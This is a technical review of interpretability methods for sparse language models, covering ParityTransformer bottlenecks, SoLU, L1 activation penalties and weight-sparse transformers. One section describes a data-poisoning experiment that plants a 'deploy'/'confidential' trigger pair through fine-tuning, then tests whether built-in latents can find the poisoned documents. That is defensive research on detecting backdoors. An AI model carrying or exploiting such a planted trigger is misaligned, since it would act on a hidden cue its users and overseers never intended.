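Few latents are active on any one token, so a model could save work by computing only the likely ones. Mixture-of-experts models save work in a similar way, sending each token to only a few of their sub-networks. But the weights of those sub-networks sit in the GPU's main memory. Moving a number from there to the arithmetic units takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as one calculation with it, according to PIRAMID, the research group that developed the ParityTransformer. The transfer is worthwhile when many tokens in a batch use the same weights. A rare latent may be active on only one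 token in a batch, so the GPU would load its direction for that token alone.

Mack and colleagues avoid the transfer by giving up learned directions. The GPU calculates each direction from the latent's number whenever it needs it.

### A direction from the parity of bits

The method writes each latent's number in binary. Each entry of the latent's direction takes its sign from the parity of a fixed subset of those bits. The entry is positive if the subset contains an even number of ones and negative if the number is odd. Each entry has size 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in the hidden state, so every direction has length one.

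Take hidden states with four entries and latents numbered 0 to 7, which need three bits. Latent 6 is 110 in binary:

| Entry | Bits it depends on | Ones among them | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 (even) | 0.5 |
| 2 | First | 1 (odd) | −0.5 |
| 3 | Second | 1 (odd) | −0.5 |
| 4 | All three | 2 (even) | 0.5 |

The direction of latent 6 is therefore (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). By the same rule, latent 2 (010) has the direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to that of latent 6. Latent 3 (011) has the direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), and its dot product with latent 6 is 0.5. The rule produces eight directions in four dimensions, and no two of them have a dot product with an absolute value above 0.5.

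The GPU has to store only the list of subsets, called the seed matrix. For d = 2,048, this matrix has 2,048 rows of 22 bits, takes up less than 6 kilobytes, and can be used to generate about 4.2 million directions. Storing just 32,768 directions as ordinary numbers would take about 134 megabytes per layer.

### The limit on overlap

If two of these directions differ in sign in h of their d entries, their dot product is 1 − 2h/d, so they are nearly perpendicular when about half the signs differ.

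The entries where two latents' directions differ depend only on which bits of the latents' numbers differ. For example, latents 6 and 2 differ in the first bit, so their directions differ in the two entries that depend on that bit, the second and the fourth. Checking each pattern of differing bits once is therefore enough to bound the overlap of all pairs.

With randomly chosen subsets, a typical dot product would be about 1/√d in size, but some pairs would overlap much more. Mack and colleagues instead took the subsets from an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings designed to remain distinguishable when some bits are corrupted. They credit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with suggesting this approach. In the code they use, named after Kloosterman, every pattern has nearly as many plus signs as minus signs. A bound from number theory limits the difference to 2√d, leaving out one entry that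 is positive in every direction. It follows that no two directions overlap by more than

2/√d + 1/d

This is about 0.06 for d = 1,024 and 0.04 for d = 2,048. By comparison, 32,768 random directions in 2,048 dimensions form about half a billion pairs, and the largest overlap among them would be about 0.13.

The first d latents are an exception to the parity rule. Each points along one coordinate of the hidden state, so the encoder can score it from that coordinate alone. Each has an overlap of exactly 1/√d with any calculated direction.

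Small overlaps add up when many latents are active. With 48 equally strong active latents and d = 2,048, the interference along an inactive latent's direction would typically be about 15% of one latent's strength. The MLP has to tolerate this interference because it receives the sum of the active directions, not a list of the active latents.

### The search for active latents

Scoring a latent means taking the dot product of its direction with the vector that enters the bottleneck. To avoid scoring the whole dictionary, Mack and colleagues arrange the latents in levels. In their three-level model, with d = 1,024, the search runs as follows:

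- The encoder reads the 1,024 coordinates and keeps the 16 largest in absolute value.
- Each of these 16 latents has 256 children on the next level. The encoder scores those 4,096 candidates and keeps 32.
- Each of these 32 has 256 children on the last level. The encoder scores 8,192 candidates and keeps 64.

The encoder thus computes about 12,000 dot products for a dictionary of 131,072 latents. The two-level models skip the last step and activate 48 of their 32,768 latents.

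A child's number is its parent's number with certain bits flipped. For example, flipping the first bit of latent 2 gives latent 6, whose direction is latent 2's direction multiplied entry by entry by (1, −1, 1, −1). All parents on a level share the same 256 flips, so the encoder can multiply the input by each parent's signs and then apply one fixed matrix to the results, which GPUs do very efficiently.

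Mack and colleagues drew the flips at random before training, so the hierarchy has no meaning at the start. A child can fire only when one of its parents does, and training has to fit the model's concepts to that rule. The rule does not guarantee a sensible hierarchy, because a latent on the middle level of the three-level model has about eight possible parents. A latent for "pig" could fire without a latent for "mammal" even if "mammal" were one of its parents.

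### Dead latents and two optional losses

In early experiments, up to 90% of the latents died. To prevent this, Mack and colleagues normalize each latent's score by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation, both estimated on the tokens where the latent is a candidate. They don't force all latents to be used about equally, as mixture-of-experts models usually do with experts, because many features are naturally rare.

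Suppose one latent usually scores 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and another usually scores 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On some token they score 5.5 and 0.8. If the encoder compared raw scores, it would pick the first latent on this token and almost every other, so the second would almost never fire. After standardisation the scores are 0.5 and 3, so the encoder picks the second latent, whose score is unusually high for its own range. Dead latents disappeared in these experiments, and rare latents could still fire rarely.

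Scores can be negative, and the encoder ranks them by absolute value. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative values of one latent usually correspond to unrelated concepts, so they treat the two signs as separate latents in their interpretability tests. The model has evidently learned to put separate features on opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues found in toy networks.

The main training loss is cross-entropy. One 1.3-billion-parameter model adds two terms. The first, with a weight of 0.05, rewards latents whose values vary a lot across the tokens where they are active, which improved sparse probing in pilot runs. The second, with a weight of 0.1, is the mean squared error between the bottleneck's input and output, and it improved automated interpretability scores. The variance term could also reward latents that mean different things at different strengths, since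 their values would vary a lot too.

These terms made the language model slightly worse. Its loss was 2.842, compared with 2.808 without them, and its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 31% to 26%. Mack and colleagues used this weaker model for SAEBench, the circuit edits and steering.

### What the bottleneck costs

Mack and colleagues trained all the ParityTransformers on 20 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained ordinary models of the same shape to about the same loss.

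| | 203 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | 12 layers, 1,024 | 24 layers, 2,048 |
| Loss, ParityTransformer (two levels) | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Loss, ordinary model | 3.135 | 2.828 |
| Tokens for the ordinary model | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Both ratios multiplied | 13.8 | 8.1 |

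Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model "at the 1.3B parameter scale". The last row suggests that only the factor of 8 applies at that scale, and that the 14 comes from the smaller model. PIRAMID gives a figure of about 10.

The estimate for the smaller model is probably too low. The learning rate usually falls at the end of training, and the loss drops quickly as it does. The small ordinary model was on a 10-billion-token schedule and stopped long before that point. At the larger size, Mack and colleagues trained two ordinary models. One also stopped early and needed 6.8 billion tokens. The other completed a 3-billion-token schedule and came within 1% of the ParityTransformer's loss. They based their ratio on the second model, which is the fairer comparison. A small ordinary model with a completed schedule might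 also need far fewer tokens.

Hashing makes training faster than learning a dictionary of the same size in every layer. The large two-level model took 1.22 times as long per token to train as an ordinary model with hashing, and 3.15 times as long with learned dictionaries. For the small three-level model, the figures were 2.06 and 16.4. The large three-level model with learned dictionaries did not fit in GPU memory, though Mack and colleagues did not try splitting it across GPUs. PIRAMID reports that the method scales to about 130,000 latents per layer at 1 billion parameters, but that refers to training speed. The trained 1.3-billion-parameter models it reports results for have 32,768 latents per layer.

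Most of the remaining inefficiency comes from learning less per token, which hashing does not fix. Mack and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck imposes "no obvious ceiling in capabilities", since their models match the ordinary ones on standard tests. But those ordinary models saw only 2 to 3 billion tokens. An ordinary model trained on all 20 billion, which the study does not include, would predict better. Takahashi and colleagues' ordinary model of the same width and depth gives a rough idea of the gap. It reached a loss of 2.23 on about 20 billion tokens of similar text. Its smaller vocabulary lowers the loss per token, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference from 2.808.

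Training the ParityTransformer still takes far less compute than training a model whose weights are mostly zero, the approach of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Mack and colleagues estimate that this approach takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary training.

### SAEBench results

For the comparison with post-hoc SAEs, Mack and colleagues trained TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model. They ran SAEBench at layer 12 of 24.

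| Test | ParityTransformer | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

The ParityTransformer also had almost no feature absorption, and beat both SAEs on that test.

The ParityTransformer leads on sparse probing by 0.016 and 0.033, less than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for a reliable difference on the original version of the test. It trails by a larger margin on automated interpretability, where post-hoc latents were easier to describe, but that is only weak evidence of better separation.

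The absorption result is more interesting, because the fixed dictionary gives a reason to expect it. In the earlier example of pigs and mammals, the SAE used one fewer latent by turning the pig direction towards the mammal direction. The ParityTransformer cannot do this because its directions are fixed and no two of them overlap by more than about 0.04.

The language model could still learn its own shortcut, representing a pig with the pig latent alone while later MLPs learn to treat that latent as a kind of mammal. A near-zero score on a spelling test does not rule this out for other concepts. The score could also be near zero because information about a word's first letter is spread thinly over many latents, so that no single one visibly takes over from the main latent. Reporting how many S-words the main latents for "starts with S" detect would distinguish this case from clean separation.

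Mack and colleagues also ran spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL, but they note that SAEBench does not recommend these tests for models below 2 billion parameters because the results are too noisy. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing methods at several L0 values between 20 and 200, but each ParityTransformer has a single L0, and changing it means training another language model.

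### Editing a few latents to change an answer

If latents match the parts of a computation, changing a few of them should be enough to change the model's answer. Mack and colleagues tested this on three tasks that earlier researchers had traced through language models:

- In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary".
- After "The nurse said that", it should predict a stereotypical "she", and after "The doctor said that", "he".
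- After "The war lasted from 1743 to 17", it should predict a later year.

Each test uses two prompts with different answers. The researchers encode the last token's hidden state for each prompt. They edit the first prompt's code one step at a time, always choosing the edit that brings the decoded vector closest to the second prompt's hidden state. After one, two or four edits, they insert the result and check whether the model ranks the second answer above the first.

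The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than four types of post-hoc SAE on all three tasks. All methods had 48 active latents. The gap was smallest for the task with names, which relies mainly on attention, and the ParityTransformer has no bottleneck in attention.

However, the rules for an edit differed. One edit in the ParityTransformer can replace an active latent with a different one, while one edit in an SAE changes the value of a single latent. Exchanging a "nurse" latent for a "doctor" latent therefore counts as one edit in the ParityTransformer and two in the SAE, which is a large difference when the maximum is four edits.

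The choice of layers may matter even more. Mack and colleagues looked for the most important layer in each model by replacing the output of an MLP or attention block at every token with its output on the other prompt. For the pronoun task they chose layer 1 in the ordinary model, where replacing the MLP's output moved the preference 94% of the way to the other answer. In the ParityTransformer they chose layer 6, where the replacement moved the preference only 15% of the way. But they edited latents only at the last token. In "The nurse said that", the occupation comes two words before the end, and by layer 1 there have been few attention layers to carry information about it to the last word. Editing the last token at that layer may therefore fail however good the SAE is. The year task has the same problem, since they chose layer 1 in the ordinary model and layer 10 in the ParityTransformer.

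Mack and colleagues do not report a simple control that replaces the whole hidden state at the last token without using any latents. This would give the highest success rate that could be expected from edits in each model. The year task is also small, with only 17 to 23 usable pairs per run, so one pair changes the success rate by about five percentage points.

### Steering and finding poisoned documents

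Mack and colleagues tested steering on 100 simple concepts, such as religion, space and war. For each concept, they found the latents that were more active on texts about it than on contrasting texts, then strengthened those latents while the model continued 30 news openings. They had GPT-4o-mini rate the continuations from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for fluency.

The ParityTransformer's highest average concept score was about 0.23, compared with about 0.18 for SAEs, and its fluency declined more slowly as steering became stronger. Both scores are well below 0.5, which the judge's instructions define as "very subtle hints", so on average neither method had much effect.

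The researchers steered every layer of the ParityTransformer at once but only layer 12 of the ordinary model, because steering had worked best that way for each model in early tests. They suggest that later bottlenecks remove the unnatural parts of a change, which lets small changes at many layers build up without damaging the text. That robustness to interference would be a real advantage of the design, but it wouldn't show that each latent stands for one concept.

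The document test is a fairer comparison, because the post-hoc SAEs and the built-in latents came from the same language model. Mack and colleagues inserted the word pair "deploy" and "confidential" at 1,024 places in the training text and fine-tuned the 203-million-parameter ParityTransformer on the altered text. The model learned to produce "confidential" after "deploy". They then mixed 100 of the poisoned documents with 12,800 clean ones and searched for the documents whose latents were most similar to those of a prompt containing "deploy". They repeated the search with the raw hidden states and with the latents of SAEs they had trained on each of the 12 layers. The SAEs had 32,768 latents and an L0 of 48, like the bottleneck.

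All three methods found poisoned documents more often for prompts containing "deploy" than for other prompts, but precision was low. The built-in latents performed about as well as the SAEs overall, and did especially well in some later layers. Poisoned documents made up 0.8% of the collection, about ten times the paper's baseline of 0.078%, so the methods beat random selection by less than the paper suggests.

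This result is stronger evidence of a practical benefit than of better feature separation. The built-in latents are available at every layer without further training, while the SAEs needed a separate training run for each layer. The SAEs also had a slight advantage because a quarter of their training examples were poisoned documents or their clean counterparts.

### What it means for the MLP to use only these latents

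Mack and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the word "feature": a direction that an SAE returns, a component that later computation depends on, and a property of the data, such as "is a noun". Researchers hope that the directions a post-hoc SAE finds are also components of the computation and properties of the data. The bottleneck guarantees that the latents are components of the MLP's computation, because the MLP receives nothing else. Whether they are also properties of the data remains an empirical question.

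An MLP could still read different concepts from different strengths of one latent, or respond to a combination of latents, as in the earlier example of "dog", "cat" and "bird". PIRAMID acknowledges that only the activations are sparse. The MLP's weights are dense, so each of its neurons can mix all 48 active latents.

PIRAMID also gives a reason to expect such combinations. Theoretical work suggests that an MLP can compute with up to about d² sparse features, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is around 4 million for d = 2,048. The seed matrix could generate that many directions, but the trained model uses 32,768, or twice as many if positive and negative values count separately. If more features than this would improve the model, training may still favor representing some of them as combinations.

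The guarantee also covers only the MLPs, because attention can still read the full original hidden state from the residual stream. Mack and colleagues tried adding a bottleneck before attention too. The loss was similar, but the latents seemed harder to interpret. PIRAMID lists attention as an unsolved problem, because it can mix information from many tokens even when each token's code is sparse. So if someone searches a ParityTransformer for a latent that tracks deception and finds none, they can conclude that no MLP receives deception as a single latent. The model might still represent it as a combination of latents, or pass it between tokens through attention.

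The design is based on the hypothesis that any dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions will produce interpretable latents when used as a sparse bottleneck. The experiments do not compare the fixed dictionary with a learned one, so it is unknown how fixing the directions affects the latents. That comparison looks affordable at the smaller model size. Mack and colleagues spent about $128 training each 203-million-parameter model, and a two-level version with learned dictionaries would cost around $400 because it runs at about a third of the speed.

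## Sparsity penalties without an autoencoder

Codebook models, TopK models and the ParityTransformer each use a special layer to limit what passes through. A simpler option is to train an ordinary transformer so that most of its neuron activations, or most of its weights, are zero. If this separated features well, the autoencoder would be unnecessary.

Some language models have fewer than 1% of their MLP neurons active per token and still reach almost the same loss as ordinary models. But much of the recent work aims to make models faster and doesn't examine what the neurons respond to. An early experiment that did examine this also found signs that some features had only become harder to see.

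### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing only the MLP's nonlinear function. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The shares add up to one, so a strongly activated neuron suppresses weaker ones. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents a feature on one of them, as (2.8, 0, 0, 0). SoLU turns this into (2.4, 0, 0, 0), which keeps about 85% of its length. A feature of the same length spread over two neurons, (2, 2, 0, 0), becomes (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0) and keeps only 44%. This creates an incentive to give each feature its own neuron, even though the loss contains no sparsity penalty.

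With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU, which subtracts the mean of the neurons' values and divides by their standard deviation. Models of 1 to 64 layers (up to about 50 billion parameters) then had nearly the same loss as ordinary ones, usually within 0.01.

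Three of the researchers measured interpretability by looking at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the proportion of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%.

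In the 64-layer model, the proportion rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers sampled 60 neurons from each model, so the difference is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. It scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement.

A more serious weakness is that the test covers only strong activations. A neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to many others when weakly active. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that the test is "probably not a good guide" for designing models whose neurons each represent one feature.

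### What the normalisation restored

The extra LayerNorm may have recovered the lost performance by undoing part of SoLU's effect. LayerNorm removes the overall scale of its input, so it turns both (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1). The spread-out feature looks weak in the neuron activations before normalisation, but later layers receive it at full strength.

SoLU can still suppress a spread-out feature when another feature strongly activates a single neuron. For example, it turns (5, 0, 1, 1) into about (4.8, 0, 0.02, 0.02). LayerNorm rescales all four values together, so the last two remain almost equal to the second. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that the model has two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

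They checked this by comparing what activated the neurons before and after normalisation. One neuron appeared to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this explanation. Among weak activations, examples that didn't fit were much more common after normalisation than before.

This was an informal test of one neuron, and the researcher knew which side of the LayerNorm each example came from. The recovery in performance is also consistent with hidden features, but it could have happened because normalisation made training easier, which was the original reason for adding the LayerNorm. The evidence is suggestive, and it shows why interpretable neurons in one place don't rule out uninterpretable features elsewhere.

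### How features can escape a sparsity penalty

The same problem can arise wherever researchers apply a sparsity penalty to only one part of a network. The penalty depends on the values in that part, while the cross-entropy depends on the model's final predictions. If a feature helps prediction, training can keep it in any form that the penalty doesn't discourage.

Training can lower an L1 penalty on ReLU neurons without making them sparser, by shrinking a feature's activations and amplifying them later. The joint SAE loss has the same loophole. Weight decay limits this by discouraging large weights, but doesn't rule it out.

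The model can also move the feature to a part of the network that isn't penalized. Attention can carry information that the MLP neurons no longer represent, and the residual stream can carry it past a sparse layer. If the penalty applies to average activity, the model can use very few neurons on most tokens and hundreds on a few others.

Counting active neurons won't reveal all these changes. A better test would include weak activations and the parts of the model without a penalty. For instance, researchers could fit new SAEs to the residual streams of a sparse model and an ordinary one, as Lai and Heimersheim did after joint training.

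### L1 penalties on neurons

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters from scratch with an L1 penalty on the MLP neurons. The penalty is a coefficient times the neurons' average absolute activation over all layers and tokens. They used ReLU because the smoother activation functions in many recent models rarely give exact zeros.

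Without an autoencoder, there is no hidden state to reconstruct, so shrinking a neuron's value isn't an error as it is in an SAE. Later weights can adapt to the smaller value.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons in each MLP. Without a penalty, an average of 911 were active per token, so 84% were already inactive. With the penalty coefficient that Cetin and colleagues recommend, 2 × 10⁻⁵, the average fell below 30, or about half a percent of the neurons. At that setting, average accuracy on seven tasks stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the unpenalised model's at all four model sizes. The average number of active neurons was lower in larger models, falling from 39 in the smallest to 24 in the largest.

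Coefficients of up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised the cross-entropy by at most 2%, which Cetin and colleagues call negligible. But at a loss of 2.5, a 2% increase would be 0.05, about a quarter of the improvement Takahashi and colleagues saw when they went from 8 to 24 layers in their ordinary models.

With the strongest penalty, less than one neuron was active on average, but a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred. Cetin and colleagues interpret this as the model reallocating capacity. The average therefore understates how much the model can still represent on particular tokens.

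Under the recommended penalty, activity was lowest on tokens such as "doi" in web links and "doesn" in "doesn't", where the next token is easy to predict. It was highest on informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". This shows where the model uses more neurons, but not what any neuron represents. The main experiments measure loss, task accuracy, speed, energy and memory, and don't test whether individual neurons are interpretable.

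With an average of 24 to 39 active neurons, the MLPs are as sparse as many SAEs, but their dictionaries are much smaller. Each MLP has fewer than three neurons per dimension of the 2,048-dimensional hidden state, while SAEs often have 16 or more latents per dimension. With so few neurons, even extreme sparsity does not guarantee separate features, as Bricken and colleagues found when they allowed only one neuron to fire at a time.

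In *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) add the L1 penalty partway through training. They first replace the MLP's smooth nonlinear function with one that gives the same outputs for positive inputs but zero for negative ones. They then set a target for the proportion of neuron values that are zero. Each training step multiplies the penalty's coefficient by 1.03 if the proportion is below the target and divides it by 1.03 if it is above. Shrinking the values without making them zero doesn't help meet the target, because small values still count as nonzero.

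With a target of 90% zeros, Lomeli and colleagues' fastest design raised the loss by 0.93%, from 2.145 to about 2.165. Its activations are much less sparse than those in Cetin and colleagues' models, since a layer of 7,168 neurons would still have about 700 active. Lomeli and colleagues evaluate sparsity, loss and speed. They aim to skip calculations for inactive neurons, which works whether or not the remaining neurons are interpretable.

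Activations can also become sparse without a penalty. In *BitSparse* (2026), the share of zero activations in a 162-million-parameter model with squared ReLU neurons rose from about 50% to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H-8B, which also uses squared ReLU, almost 93% were zero. Training with such functions commonly produces many zeros, so a large proportion of them is weak evidence that a model has separated its features.

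*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) uses a penalty that approximates the number of nonzero activations. The penalty weights each layer by how much arithmetic a zero there would save. This makes sense for hardware efficiency, but the layer where a zero saves the most arithmetic isn't necessarily the one whose features are hardest to separate.

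The best evidence that sparse neurons can be easier to interpret is still the automated interpretability scores in Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina's *Sparse Transformer*. But their model had very wide MLPs and a fixed limit on active neurons, so the result may not hold for MLPs of normal width trained with an L1 penalty.

### Sparse activity and sparse connections

Sparse neurons, sparse latents and sparse weights simplify different parts of a model:

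| What is sparse | What is mostly zero | What can still be complicated |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The MLP's activations on each token | The weights into and out of every neuron |
| Post-hoc SAE latents | A separate description of each hidden state | The model's own activations and weights |
| Latents in a sparse bottleneck | The code that the next block receives | The weights that process the code |
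| Weights | The model's connections, for every token | How many neurons are active, and how strongly |

An L1 penalty on neuron activations can leave 30 neurons active on a token, but each may be connected to all 2,048 entries of the hidden state. A researcher may have to trace thousands of connections to understand why one neuron fired. In a weight-sparse model, many more neurons may be active, but each has only a few connections.

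Fixing the number of nonzero weights also creates an incentive to store each feature in few coordinates, because reading a feature that is spread out takes more weights. Reading a feature stored as (1, 0, 0, 0) takes one weight, while reading one stored as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) at full strength, without help from other features, takes four. If ten neurons use the feature, that is 10 weights in the first case and 40 in the second.

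### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers trained transformers with mostly zero weights on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The zeroed weights still received updates, so they could return if they grew large enough. Training started with dense weights and usually reached the final sparsity halfway through. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

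The limit covers every weight matrix, including the token embeddings, so the model has fewer unconstrained places to represent features than it would under a penalty on one layer. The one deliberate exception is a dense table that adjusts the prediction based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs of tokens.

They tested the models on 20 simple choices between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages over the training data, so those parts could no longer respond to the input.

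At the same pretraining and task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the circuit's task. This is stronger evidence of what a part of the model does than a label that fits a neuron's activations. Shi and colleagues likewise reserve the strongest claims about a feature for studies that intervene on it and measure the change in behaviour.

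The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Even a simple circuit can have a feature with several meanings. In a circuit for nested lists, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and the strength of the result indicates how deeply the list is nested. Treating this strength as simply on or off would lose that distinction. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and they used this to make the model close nested lists incorrectly. The same trick worked on dense models of similar ability.

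More complex tasks still involved polysemantic neurons. The measures of simplicity also sometimes conflicted. Reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but generally made it harder to replace each activation with one of two values without harming performance. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but tended to make circuits larger.

Most of these models have sparse weights and also keep only the largest quarter of activations at many points. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between pretraining loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Sparser weights also made the residual stream's activity more concentrated without any direct pressure on it. On this evidence, making activations as sparse as possible is not the best way to simplify a model's computation.

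The main obstacle is that these sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. GPUs are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and can't easily skip scattered zeros. Making the models wider improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

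A later study examined individual weights instead of whole circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The study covered a weight-sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M.

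The 16-fold reduction in circuit size comes from comparing the sparse model's circuits with circuits made of a dense model's neurons and other individual coordinates. A circuit of SAE latents from the dense model might also have been smaller, so the comparison doesn't show that sparse weights separate features better than a post-hoc SAE.

The OpenAI team also tried using a sparse model to explain an already trained dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' hidden states before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge is effectively an SAE on the dense model, but its latents are the hidden-state entries of a working sparse model. The loss penalizes translation errors in both directions, as well as deviations from the dense model's predictions when computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

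In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers chose both signals by hand and describe these results as preliminary. The edits show that a feature from the sparse model can influence the dense one, but the dense model may compute that feature differently.
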